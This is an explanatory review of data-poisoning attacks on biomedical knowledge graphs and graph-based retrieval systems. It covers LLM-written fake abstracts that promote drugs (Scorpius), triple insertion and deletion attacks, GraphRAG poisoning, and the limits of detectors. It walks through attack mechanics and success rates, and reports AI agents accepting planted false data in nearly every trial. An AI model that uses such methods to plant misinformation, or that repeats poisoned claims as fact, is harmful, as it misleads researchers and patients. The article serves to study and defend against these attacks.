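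But the vote only decides which relation to store, not whether to store one. If no earlier sentence connects drug X with disease Y, the planted sentence supplies the only vote, and the graph stores its relation. The millions of abstracts that never mention the two together don't count against it, and the vote has no option for "no effect".

Almost all drug–disease pairs have no link in the graph. Its 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases form about 88.6 million possible pairs. Yang and colleagues put the average number of links per node at roughly ten, so the whole graph can't hold many more than 600,000 links, and more than 99% of the pairs must have none. An attacker promoting a new use for a drug will nearly always choose an unlinked pair, since a use that already has a link isn't new.

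A similar problem arises during training. Each triple that survives the vote counts once, so a treatment supported by thousands of abstracts has no more weight than one supported by a single sentence. The published version of GNBR gives each relation a support score between 0 and 1. Metformin as a treatment for type 2 diabetes, for example, scores 0.999. But the graph in the Scorpius experiment kept only the winning relation.

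A builder could require at least two supporting papers before storing a link. That would have stopped these single-abstract attacks, but an attacker could write a second paper. The graph would also miss every genuine discovery until a second paper supported it.

### Which drugs and graphs were easiest to manipulate

Rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. The researchers simulated a new drug by deleting every existing link of the drug they wanted to promote. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) explain the mathematical reason in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*. The more facts an entity takes part in, the less a change to any one of its neighbours can move its embedding. The invented example works for the same reason. Many entities take part in very few facts, and in the version of GNBR described in *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off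 for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, the median entity has only three links.

For the single-disease attacks, Yang and colleagues chose the 80 drugs that Medline mentions most often and paired each with five random diseases. These should be among the hardest drugs to move, so the results probably understate the risk for an obscure one. A new drug has few existing links, and the company selling it has a strong motive to promote it.

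An honest but mistaken first report about a new drug would raise the drug's ranking in the same way. Any graph that responds quickly to the first report of a real discovery will have this weakness to some degree.

Poisoning worked less well as the graph grew larger and more varied, but at the low defence level it still had a clear effect on the largest version. The researchers cut their graph in steps from about 60,000 nodes to 20,000, removing the least connected nodes first, and also enlarged it to 120,000 nodes and ten types of entity by adding links from PrimeKG. To make the comparison fair, they picked drugs with the same starting rank at each size.

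The graph built from preprints was more vulnerable, perhaps for a similar reason, though Yang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of reviewed papers. They built it from a year of papers on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and trimmed the Medline graph to the same 15,142 nodes, but did not match the number of links. The trimmed Medline graph still drew on a far larger literature, so its drugs probably had more links each, which alone would make them harder to move. When the aim was general prominence, the preprint graph was more vulnerable only at the low defence level.

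### How far the results apply

Scorpius produced only abstracts. A real attacker would also need methods, data and figures good enough to pass screening at a journal or preprint server.

The language models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date. Better models probably wouldn't raise the rankings much for a single disease, because Scorpius already came close to the results of direct insertion. They would help an attacker more with the earlier step of producing a complete paper that gets past screeners and reviewers.

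The pipeline also ignored publication dates, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They expect emerging topics such as COVID-19 to be more attractive targets because more people are watching them. Dates could also help defend against poisoning, because a scientist who could see that a drug's high rank depended on one paper from last month would have good reason to wait.

The experiment measured the drug's rank, not harm to patients. A drug in the top ten is a candidate for further study. Researchers would normally review the evidence and test the drug in the laboratory before giving it to anyone, and a useless drug should fail one of these checks. The more likely harm is that researchers waste time and money on the promoted drug and miss real candidates that it pushed down the list. Yang and colleagues warn of substantial consequences for drug discovery and clinical studies.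 They name commercial systems that use graphs of this kind, including one from the company Standigm that researchers used to study a lung-scarring disease, but they did not attack any of them.

### Attacks that assume access to the graph

Earlier researchers mostly let the attacker change the graph directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe their 2019 paper as the first study of how vulnerable knowledge graph embeddings are. Their attacker can add or delete a limited number of facts to make a chosen fact look more or less plausible. The program calculates which way an entity's embedding would have to move, scores every possible change by how far it would push the embedding that way, and makes the highest-scoring changes. This took under 15 seconds per target on a laptop.

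They tested the attack on two standard graphs, using 100 true facts left out of the training data. One graph was WN18, which records relations between English words. The table gives the share of WN18 cases in which the correct entity ranked in the top ten.

| Embedding method | No attack | Six facts added per target | One fact deleted per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
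| TransR | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RESCAL | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

Deleting one well-chosen fact did far more damage than adding six. This is mildly reassuring for medical graphs, because someone who plants papers can't delete anything. But well-chosen additions alone still lowered the ranks of true facts, and did so much more than random ones. An outsider might therefore be able to hide a side effect that the graph would otherwise predict.

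Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also tried an indirect attack that changed only facts about the target's neighbours, which would be harder to trace. It needed 20 added facts per target on WN18 and 60 on the other graph, and it usually had a smaller effect than the direct attack.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, suppressed a true fact in another way, by adding triples that raised the scores of decoys, false facts that compete with the true one for a high rank. The most dependable method exploited symmetry, the tendency of a model trained on "a is related to b" to give "b is related to a" a high score as well. DistMult is an extreme case, because swapping u and v in its formula leaves the score unchanged. In a second paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021),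 they used tools for explaining a model's predictions to find the training triples that mattered most to a target, then deleted those triples or added altered copies. This lowered the targets' ranks by up to 62% more than earlier attacks did.

Yang and colleagues call it impractical to assume that an attacker has direct access to the graph, and present Scorpius as the first attack to start from a collection of papers. Their objection is right for a graph that software mines from journals, but anyone can edit Wikidata. A builder who imports its triples gives those editors close to the access that earlier attacks assumed, including the power to delete triples.

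In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues studied a more recent attack that would suit an openly editable graph. The attacker sees only the scores the model returns, not its internal numbers, and tries to make the model worse overall rather than promote one drug. To do this, the attacker corrupts triples from whichever part of the score range turns out to affect the model most. The researchers ran 9,792 experiments with eight embedding methods on five graphs, including a small medical graph of 135 entities drawn from the Unified Medical Language System.

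On the medical graph, corrupting a selected 2% of the training triples, about 100 of them, lowered DistMult's accuracy (the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank) by 6.9%, compared with 5.1% when the triples were chosen at random. This small advantage may be partly luck, because the researchers divided the score range into ten parts and reported whichever did the most damage. General sabotage also seems to require changing many more triples than promoting a single drug does, since 2% of a graph the size of the one that Scorpius attacked would be thousands of triples.

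Memariani and colleagues also found that the most damaging triples differ between dense and sparse graphs. In dense graphs, they tended to be triples that the model scored fairly high but usually not the highest, probably because the highest-scoring triples have plenty of other facts to back them up. In sparse graphs, low-scoring triples often mattered more. The researchers suggest that these involve rare entities, for which each triple is a large part of the available evidence. This fits the finding that rare drugs are easier to promote, but it does not replicate Scorpius, since the attack had a different aim and planted no papers.

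Other recent attacks, including *KEPo* and *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), target systems in which a language model or AI agent reasons from the graph, so the attacker tries to produce a wrong answer and not just a higher rank.

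## What happens when AI systems answer medical questions from a poisoned graph?

Link prediction gives researchers a list of candidate drugs to investigate, whereas a question-answering system gives its user a finished answer, so people have fewer chances to catch a false triple. In tests on medical questions, attacks succeeded between about 10% and 97% of the time. Much of that range comes from differences between the systems and in how researchers defined success.

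### Fetching triples and generating an answer

Graph-based retrieval works in two steps. A program called the retriever first selects the triples that seem relevant to a question. A language model then receives the question together with those triples and writes the answer. In symbols,

S = Retriever(q, G)

a = Model(q, S)

where q is the question, G is the whole graph, S is the small set of selected triples and a is the answer. Some retrievers start from a disease named in the question, as Soman and colleagues' system does. Others pick the triples whose wording is closest to the question, or have a language model propose a route through the graph, such as drug to gene to disease, and then fetch triples that fit the route.

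Suppose a user asks whether drug X might help with disease Y. The graph holds the true triple (gene G, promotes, disease Y) but nothing that connects drug X to either of them. An attacker then plants (drug X, inhibits, gene G). The retriever can now find an unbroken chain:

drug X → inhibits → gene G → promotes → disease Y

The language model answers that drug X looks promising, since a drug that blocks a harmful gene could help. The reasoning is sensible and half of the evidence is true, so a user who looks up gene G and disease Y will find genuine papers that support the link. The false claim that drug X blocks gene G may come from a paper that, like the pregabalin abstract, never mentions the disease.

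The attack can fail if the retriever selects other triples, or if the language model ignores the planted one because it conflicts with the rest of the evidence or with what the model learned in training.

### An early attack on a medical graph

In 2023, Xi, Du and colleagues published *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of this problem. Their attack, ROAR, predates the wide use of language models to answer questions from knowledge graphs. The system they attacked answered logical queries with embeddings and had no language model. Their medical graph had about 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts, which they took from DrugBank, GNBR and Hetionet.

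The system handled two types of medical query. A diagnosis query asks which disease fits a set of clinical findings. A treatment query goes one link further and asks what treats that disease, without naming it. For a patient with a sore throat and a fever, the treatment query is:

find t such that, for some disease d, (sore throat, present in, d) and (fever, present in, d) and (d, treated by, t)

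The software starts from the embedding of each symptom and calculates where a disease with that symptom should lie. It combines these estimates into one, calculates from there where a treatment should lie, and returns the treatments whose embeddings are nearest. It can therefore answer even when some links are missing from the graph, but there is no fixed chain of triples for a user to inspect.

In their main treatment attack, Xi and colleagues tried to make the system answer "throat lozenges" to every query that included a sore throat. The unpoisoned system ranked lozenges low. They compared planting false facts in the graph with adding misleading evidence to the query, such as an extra finding in a patient's record. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared in the top five.

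| Attack | Treatment queries | Diagnosis queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Planted facts only | 86% | 37% |
| Misleading evidence only | 94% | 42% |
| Both | 97% | 52% |

Xi and colleagues report a 97% success rate on treatment queries for an attack that combines planted facts with altered queries. Someone who can only add to a graph's sources can't control what a doctor types, so the 86% rate for planted facts alone is more relevant. The attacker in that test still had a copy of half the graph and could insert chosen triples without having to write papers. Planted facts alone succeeded about 60% of the time when the attacker prepared the attack on a different type of embedding model from the one in use.

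Diagnoses were harder to manipulate than treatments. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the graph's structure, which links each treatment to about 16 diagnoses on average. In a test on computer-security queries, the attack was also weaker when queries contained more separate clues, because the answer had to satisfy all of them. A doctor who enters several findings may also get some protection, though the researchers didn't test this on the medical graph.

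It is easier to add a wrong answer to the top five than to remove a correct one. In a separate test, Xi and colleagues tried only to remove the correct answers. Planted facts reduced the share of treatment queries with a correct answer in the top five from 78% to 68%. A doctor using the poisoned system would probably still have seen a correct treatment in many cases, with a wrong one beside it.

Neither the planted facts nor the combined attack lowered accuracy on other medical queries by more than two percentage points in the main test. A developer who tested the system on a random sample of questions would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

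### Planted triples that reach the model but not the answer

*RAG Safety* reports a similar attack on four systems that do use language models. The graph was Freebase, a large collection of general knowledge, so the questions were about subjects such as films and politicians, not medicine. The attacker knew each question but not its correct answer, and could add up to 20 triples per question, using only entities and relations already in the graph. The part of the graph around each question held about 4,200 triples on average.

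The researchers scored the answers using F1 and exact match. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. Exact match requires the whole list to be right. The results below are percentages for the easier of their two sets of questions.

| Retrieval method | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
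| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 34.5 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 25.9 |

On the easier set, the four methods lost 10–46% of their F1 score and 19–81% of their exact matches. On the harder set, where the researchers tested three of the four, the losses were 10–34% and 15–43%. Adding the same number of random false triples did much less damage. For example, RoG's F1 score on the easier set fell only to 67.4.

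Exact match overstates the damage because it counts an otherwise correct list as wrong if it includes one extra wrong answer. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the easier questions, compared with 86% before the attack. The average share of its answers that were correct fell further, from 74% to 34%. A medical system that failed in this way would list drug X with the real treatments, and the user would have no obvious way to tell them apart.

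The researchers traced the planted triples through RoG and SubgraphRAG to see where the attack succeeded or failed. The retrievers fetched at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, so retrieval offered almost no protection. The language models offered more. On the harder questions, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer only about half of the time when its retriever had fetched one. But when a planted answer did appear in the output, it usually made up a large part of the final list.

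One question was which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, to a government post. Before the attack, RoG answered Spanish. The planted triples included one that made her a German national and another that made Italian a language of Chile. RoG's retriever fetched false paths to five languages, and the system answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. It left out Dutch and Portuguese, although the evidence for them was no worse than the evidence for Italian. The researchers suggest that language models filter retrieved material using what they already know, but the filtering looks fairly arbitrary here.

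The harm from poisoning seems to depend partly on how a system uses its language model. RoG relies entirely on a model trained to work with its graph. GCR uses a similar model only to propose answers and has a general-purpose model choose among them, which may be why it lost much less accuracy. The researchers also gave RoG's retrieved triples to several other models. RoG's own model beat GPT-4 by nine points of F1 with a clean graph but by less than a point with a poisoned one, so training a model to rely on a graph evidently helps only when the graph is correct.

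These findings may also apply to medicine, where the problem could be worse. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about Chile, so they can sometimes reject a false statement about it. It includes much less about a rare disease or a new drug, so the models' own knowledge would probably protect users less on these topics, which are also where the graph is easiest to poison.

### Are graphs harder to poison than plain text?

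The systems described so far start from a finished graph. Others build one from whatever documents the developer supplies. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, a language model reads each passage, extracts entities and relations, and writes a short description of each. The software then groups closely linked entities into "communities" and summarises each group. To answer a question, it can retrieve descriptions, relations, summaries and passages of the original text. LightRAG is a simpler system of the same type. In both systems, any document that the developer collects can change the graph, so attackers don't need to edit it directly.

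In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these systems with ordinary text retrieval, which uses no graph and gives the language model the passages most similar to the question. They first tried an existing attack, PoisonedRAG, which plants passages that state a wrong answer to a particular question. On about 300 medical questions, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time against ordinary retrieval, 58.9% against GraphRAG and 56.8% against LightRAG. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the figures can include questions that the systems would have got wrong anyway.

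Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. First, when the software builds the graph, a language model has to turn each planted passage into entities and relations, and it may leave out the important part. If it is given true and false statements together, it also tends to write a description that agrees with the more coherent account. Second, when the retriever ranks relations, it favours entities with many links, and a planted answer usually has few. In the running example, the established treatments for disease Y have links to genes, trials and side effects, while drug X has only its one planted link to Y.

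The researchers then designed an attack, GRAGPoison, that uses the structure of the graph. Many questions depend on the same relation. For example, "Which drugs slow disease Y?" and "Which early test detects disease Y?" may both depend on the fact that gene G promotes the disease. If planted text leads the system to use a different gene, both answers can be wrong, even though the text contains neither answer. GRAGPoison looks for these shared relations, plants a false alternative to each, and adds supporting links so that the retriever ranks the alternative highly. The attacker works out the likely relations from the questions alone, without seeing the graph.

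On the medical questions, GRAGPoison succeeded 75.8% of the time against GraphRAG and 78.6% against LightRAG. When only one specific wrong answer counted as success, the rate against GraphRAG was still 73.8%. Across the four subjects tested, each planted relation affected between 2 and 3.5 questions on average, and the medical attack needed about a fifth less text per question than PoisonedRAG. Without the supporting links, success rates in the four subjects were roughly 40 to 60 percentage points lower. As with ROAR, answers to questions the attack did not target stayed the same.

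The features that weakened the simpler attack therefore helped the better one, because a retriever that favors well-connected entities will rank an isolated false fact low but promote one that has enough connections.

*KEPo* retested both attacks and tested a new one on a different set of medical questions. The new attack invents a history in which accepted knowledge gradually gives way to the false claim. This ties the claim to well-connected facts already in the graph and makes it look like the latest finding. Medical systems should favor newer findings because treatments and recommended doses change, so the attack exploits a preference that developers would want to keep.

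The table gives the percentage of answers that supported the attacker's chosen claim. Local search retrieves individual entities and relations, while global search uses summaries of whole communities of related entities. HippoRAG 2 is a third graph-based system.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text retrieval | 72.2 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 15.2 | 28.7 | 63.2 |
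| GraphRAG, global search | 10.4 | 12.6 | 43.3 |
| LightRAG, local search | 14.8 | 29.7 | 57.4 |
| LightRAG, global search | 13.4 | 21.9 | 42.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 39.9 |

Global search was harder to attack in every case. A few planted passages make up a small part of a community, so they have little effect on its summary. KEPo also reports that its attack changed the answer to the attacker's for 50.5% of the medical questions that GraphRAG had previously answered correctly with local search, and for 38.4% with global search.

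The results in the table support Liang and colleagues' finding that graphs weaken PoisonedRAG, and suggest a much larger effect. But the results for GRAGPoison are very different. It produced its chosen wrong answer on 73.8% of medical questions in Liang and colleagues' own test of GraphRAG, and on no more than 28.7% in this one. The two teams used different questions and document collections, and GRAGPoison depends on finding relations that several questions share. Each team also compared an attack it had designed with the others, which tends to favour the new method. These percentages are evidence that an attack can work, but not good estimates of how often it would work on a particular hospital's system.

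A November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), compared attacks on the text and the graph within one system, using the same definition of success for both. It used the UK's building regulations, where most answers are numbers that can be checked. The registered prediction was that poisoning through shared relations would succeed on more questions than poisoning through text. But with the same number of planted passages per question, the text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and the shared-relation attack on 22.

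The difference could be due to chance once the thesis corrects for the number of hypotheses it tested, so it does not establish that the text attack is better. The thesis also used a weaker version of the shared-relation attack, one that did not present the false relation as newer than the true one. But the result does not support the idea that the graph is easier to attack.

Success rates were lower than in the medical studies, partly because success was defined more strictly. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's number and omitted the correct one. The correct number was missing from about six in ten answers under the text attack and about half under the graph attack, so many attacks removed the correct number without inserting the attacker's. As in *RAG Safety*, retrieval did little to stop the attacks. Even with a single planted passage per question, the system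 cited that passage every time.

A strict definition of attack success can also miss harmful answers. The thesis separately tested three forged amendments to the regulations. All 18 answers presented the forged number as current, but none counted as a successful attack because they also mentioned the old number. The scoring even marked many of them correct. The medical equivalent would be a chatbot that gives the right dose of a drug and then falsely adds that a recent guideline has doubled it.

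A reader could not have judged the answers' accuracy by their tone. In a test by He, planting false text throughout the system lowered accuracy among the answered questions by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers using firm language such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points.

The thesis also found that false claims can reach the answer through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, a route that a medical developer could easily overlook. LightRAG merges statements from different documents into these descriptions without recording which document each statement came from. In two cases that the thesis examined closely, a filter kept every planted passage away from the language model, but the false claim still reached the model through the descriptions. A curator who blocks a fraudulent paper in such a system may leave its claims in place.

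### How the wording of the question changes the result

*Oracle Poisoning* reports the highest success rates, but its graph describes software code rather than medicine. The graph has about 42 million nodes and records facts such as which functions call which others. The researchers could write to the graph directly, so they didn't need to plant a document or get extraction software to read it.

The systems were AI agents, meaning language models that decide when to use a tool such as a graph search. In the main test, the researchers invented a function that supposedly removed malicious input before it reached a database. Before they changed the graph, an agent correctly replied that it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, they asked nine models directly whether the code was protected. The models accepted the false data in 269 of 270 trials, and the remaining trial timed out.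 In a second test, the graph listed a fake new version of a software package, and the models accepted it in all 270 trials.

Two details slightly weaken the first result. Raters had classed six of the 269 answers as mixed, but the researchers counted them as trusting because those answers accepted the false premise with only minor caveats. All nine models are also older than today's leading ones, so the study can't show whether newer models are more cautious.

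The wording of the question mattered far more. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the code's security, the share of answers that trusted the false data fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the paper, the models hedged because nobody had asked them for a verdict, so the lower rates do not mean that they had spotted the forgery.

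A medical user could run into the same difference. A single planted triple is enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as "Does drug X treat disease Y?" If the user instead asks "What is known about treating disease Y?", the model may discuss several treatments and how good the evidence is for each. The open question may be safer, but patients and busy doctors have good reason to ask the yes-or-no one.

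Models also usually rejected false data that looked wrong. They never trusted entries with suspicious names, and they trusted entries with a smaller flaw in 15% to 32% of trials. When the graph recommended obviously insecure code as good practice, three models accepted the advice in at most 20% of trials. The models could not check where the content came from, so they judged whether it was plausible. They would presumably accept a modest false claim about an obscure drug, but might reject one that any pharmacist would recognise as dangerous.

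Finally, the outcome could depend on how the data reached the model. GPT-5.1 treated the false data as reliable in every trial when it came from a graph search, but in none when the researchers pasted the same data into the conversation as text. A hospital that tests its chatbot by pasting false facts into a chat window could therefore wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe.

### When the graph is the fact-checker

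Some developers use a graph to check answers after a language model has written them. Alber and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper as a remedy for models that had learned medical misinformation in training. They had found that poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem.

Their method extracts the medical statements from a model's output, turns them into triples and looks for each one in a biomedical knowledge graph. If the graph contains no match, the software flags the statement as possible misinformation. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Here F1 combines the share of harmful content caught, R, with the share of flags that were justified, P:

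F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7% imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this design, because no graph contains every true medical fact.

A poisoned graph would defeat this check. If an attacker has planted (drug X, treats, disease Y), the software finds a match for that claim and lets it through. A user who knows that the answer passed a check is also likely to trust it more.

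Alber and colleagues did not test their method with a poisoned graph, so there is no measurement of how much poisoning would reduce its performance. Its average performance would probably barely change, because one planted triple disables the check for one claim, and a test set of thousands of statements is unlikely to include that claim. The developer could still report a detection rate of about 92% while the one falsehood that somebody had paid to promote passed the check.

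The problem is worse when a developer uses the same graph to supply the evidence and to check the answer. The false triple leads the model to recommend drug X, and the software then finds the same triple and confirms the recommendation. Checking against a second graph would catch the error only if the planted claim had not also reached that graph through a shared source.

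## How well can false triples be detected?

Existing checks catch many accidental errors in medical graphs, but they do much worse when an attacker has chosen a false triple to look plausible. A builder can check whether a triple has the right form, fits the rest of the graph, and has support in published papers. A false triple such as (drug X, treats, disease Y) can pass all three checks if the attacker has published a paper that supports it.

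A check's detection rate is the share of false triples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of true triples it flags by mistake. Making a check stricter usually raises both.

### Type and schema rules

A schema check rejects triples whose relation cannot join those kinds of entity, such as (gene G, treats, disease Y). It takes so little compute that it can run on every triple during ingestion, and it catches mistakes such as a gene that the software has labelled as a drug.

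Most errors probably fit the schema, though. Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used language models to turn 40 cancer reports into two graphs of 18,000 to 19,000 triples each. A schema check found 25 inconsistent entities in one graph and 41 in the other. Yet the researchers rated about a quarter of the attributes extracted from the reports, such as tumour size, as incorrect. The two results use different units, entities and attributes, but the gap between them is large.

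*Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025), a paper on using several language models to find errors, lists (Harvard University, is located in, New York) as an incorrect triple. A schema would miss this error because a university can be located in New York. Planted triples are likely to contain the same kind of error. Scorpius considered only links whose combination of entity types and relation already occurred in the graph, so a type check based on that graph would have passed every one.

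Some researchers use a score instead of a yes-or-no rule. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease*, scored triples that GPT-4 had written about kidney disease. Their measure of type compatibility is

J = |H ∩ T| ÷ |H ∪ T|

where H and T are the sets of categories to which the triple's subject and object belong in a catalogue of kidney-disease terms. The average was 0.84 out of 1, which the researchers consider good. But the relation doesn't appear in the formula, so (drug X, treats, disease Y) and (drug X, causes, disease Y) get the same score.

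Kumar and colleagues also scored how central each entity is in the catalogue, and the average was 0.94. A false triple about a common drug would score higher on this measure than a true one about an obscure drug. They tested no deliberately false triples, so the high averages don't show that either score could detect one.

### Logical rules and contradictions

Logical rules compare a triple with other triples in the graph. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2020) looked for false triples in a COVID-19 graph using BioGRER, a system that combines such rules with embeddings (*Biomedical Knowledge Graph Refinement with Embedding and Logic Rules*).

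Some of the rules support a triple. For example, if protein A interacts with protein B, then B interacts with A. Other rules count against a triple. The gene MKRN3 produces a protein of the same name, which interacts with the protein NPTX1. A "block" rule infers from these two facts that MKRN3 does not also produce NPTX1, which comes from a gene on a different chromosome. A "conflict" rule needs only one other triple. For example, the process that breaks down morphine takes morphine as its input, so morphine can't also be its output.

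BioGRER turns the rules that apply to a triple into a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ), with f = Σ ± wN

Here w is a rule's weight, N is the number of times the rule applies to the triple, and the sign is plus for supporting rules and minus for the others. The software learns the weights from the graph while it trains the embeddings.

To test the system, Zhao and colleagues used a part of the graph with 3,000 entities and about 376,000 links, and generated 10,000 random triples that the full graph did not contain. They searched PubMed and Google for 100 of these and found no support for 97. They mixed those 97 with 103 existing triples, which they assumed were true. The table converts their percentages for this small test into counts. TransE is a standard embedding method, CHEEP relies on patterns in the graph, and Node+Path combines several kinds of evidence.

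| Method | False triples found, of 97 | True triples wrongly flagged, of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| CHEEP | 3 | 0 |
| TransE | 6 | 93 |
| Node+Path | 11 | 59 |
| BioGRER | 27 | 14 |
| BioGRER, with rules and embeddings both scoring | 29 | 11 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that BioGRER significantly outperforms the other methods, but the results for those methods look wrong. TransE flagged 90% of the true triples and 6% of the false ones, which is far worse than chance. Reversing its classifications would have caught 91 false triples with only 10 false alarms, a much better result than BioGRER's. On a larger test with 5,000 true and 5,000 false triples, the percentages for TransE imply about 5,600 false alarms, more than the 5,000 true triples in the test. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that rules beat embeddings.

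BioGRER's own counts are at least possible, but they show modest performance. Its better version missed about 70% of the false triples and wrongly flagged about 10% of the true ones.

The false triples were also easier to recognise than an attacker's would be, because the researchers generated them at random. With 3,000 entities and 107 relations, there are 963 million possible triples, and the graph contained about 0.04% of them. Most random triples therefore join unrelated entities, perhaps with a relation that makes no sense for either. An attacker would choose a real drug, a disease it might treat, and the right relation between them. A method that misses most random errors is unlikely to detect more of these plausible ones.

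In the MKRN3 example, all the embedding methods accepted the false claim that this gene produces NPTX1, while BioGRER rejected it because of the block rule. Rules can help here because genes and their products follow strict biological rules, but treatments don't. No general rule of biology prevents drug X from treating disease Y, and even a rule that looks safe can have exceptions. For example, some drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat can also cause one, so a rule that a drug never treats a condition it causes would reject true facts.

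Checking for contradictions can expose a false triple only if the graph contains a fact that conflicts with it. Almost all drug–disease pairs in the graph that Scorpius attacked had no link, so a planted treatment claim would usually have nothing to contradict.

When two sources do disagree, the software still has to determine which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues mention two studies from 2010, only one of which found an association between bisphosphonates, a group of bone drugs, and cancer of the oesophagus. Both were genuine research, so a curator alerted to the disagreement would know to read further but not which triple to delete.

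Detection is also harder if the software learns its rules from the graph it is checking. Zhao and colleagues assumed that every existing triple was true. If some were already false, they could make a useful rule look unreliable and weaken the check on triples added later.

### Plausibility scores from embeddings

The embeddings used for link prediction can also serve as a check, because a triple with a low score fits the rest of the graph badly. This works on pairs of entities that no explicit rule covers. But the check can fail if a builder trains the embeddings on new triples before scoring them. In the earlier invented example, drug X scored 2 for disease Y before the planted triple entered the training data and 8.5 afterwards, which was the highest score of all.

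A false triple can also distort the embeddings of other entities, including embeddings that a builder would use to look for it. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that many models update an entity's embedding with information from its neighbours without distinguishing reliable triples from doubtful ones. The paper proposes a detector called CAGED to reduce this problem. According to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), CAGED treats each triple as a point in a larger network and learns how credible it is from its connections to other triples. HEAR, another detector in the survey, uses the other paths between the two entities. For instance, if drug X acts on a gene involved in disease Y, that path makes it more believable that X treats Y.

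Another approach is to compress the graph and see which triples survive. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) describes a model that learns to rebuild a graph from a small set of essential triples, with the help of entity types. The model gives every triple a value in the rebuilt graph, and the software treats original triples with values below 0.5 as noise. This should remove isolated mistakes, but it may also remove unusual true facts and keep lies that fit a general pattern.

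These methods don't need a list of known errors. Few such lists exist, and according to the survey, this shortage of reliable labels for false knowledge is the main difficulty in the field. Researchers therefore often have to create errors to test detectors on, as Zhao and colleagues did, and a detector that catches these errors may still be of little use against a deliberate attack.

Kumar and colleagues avoided training on the suspect graph by taking their embeddings from PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers. They treated a triple as plausible if the subject's list of numbers plus the relation's came close to the object's:

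d = ‖h + r − t‖²

where h, r and t are the three lists and a smaller d is better. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the scores averaged 0.79 and all lay between 0.75 and 0.83. The researchers read this as strong plausibility. But such a narrow range could also mean that the measure barely distinguishes one medical statement from another. A test with false triples would show which explanation is right.

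Only two of the plausibility filters discussed here come from experiments with real attacks. The first, the link filter in the Scorpius experiment, worked best at its strictest setting, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this setting also removed many real links and made the graph less useful for ranking drugs.

A link that the graph's embeddings would never have predicted may change the rankings a lot, but this kind of filter can easily flag it, which is why Scorpius favoured plausible links. A filter strict enough to remove fairly plausible false links will also remove fairly plausible true ones. Yang and colleagues hope to improve the filter by training it on labelled examples, which would have to come from simulated attacks because nobody has a collection of real ones.

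The second filter comes from the ROAR study. Xi and colleagues reasoned that planted facts should fit badly with the entities around them, so they scored every fact for fit and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. The table shows how this affected questions that the attack did not target, measured by the share with a correct answer in the top five.

| Facts deleted | Medical diagnosis | Software vulnerabilities | General knowledge |
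|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 84% | 93% | 66% |
| 30% | 67% | 72% | 48% |

Deleting 10% of the facts lowered the medical system's accuracy by only three percentage points, which might be acceptable if it stopped an attack. Deleting 30% lowered accuracy by 20 points, which would have made the system much worse for every user to protect a few. Xi and colleagues describe a delicate trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack.

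The filter is also very wasteful. It would delete a tenth of the medical graph, or about 560,000 facts, while ROAR worked well with 100 planted facts or fewer. Even if the filter caught all 100, the attacker would have planted less than 0.1% of the deleted facts. The filter might also miss them, because ROAR used a score for fit when choosing what to plant.

### Can a language model spot a fake paper?

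Software that looks only at triples ignores most of the paper. A language model can read the abstract and consider whether the study makes sense. Yang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 screen papers for their graph. GPT-4 could not effectively tell the fake abstracts from real ones, and 78.2% of the fakes passed even a strict version of the check.

In a separate evaluation, human readers also could not readily distinguish Scorpius's abstracts from ones written by people. GPT-4 rated Scorpius's abstracts slightly lower for coherence than abstracts written by ChatGPT alone, but higher for scientific faithfulness, which suggests that it would have difficulty rejecting them as fabricated.

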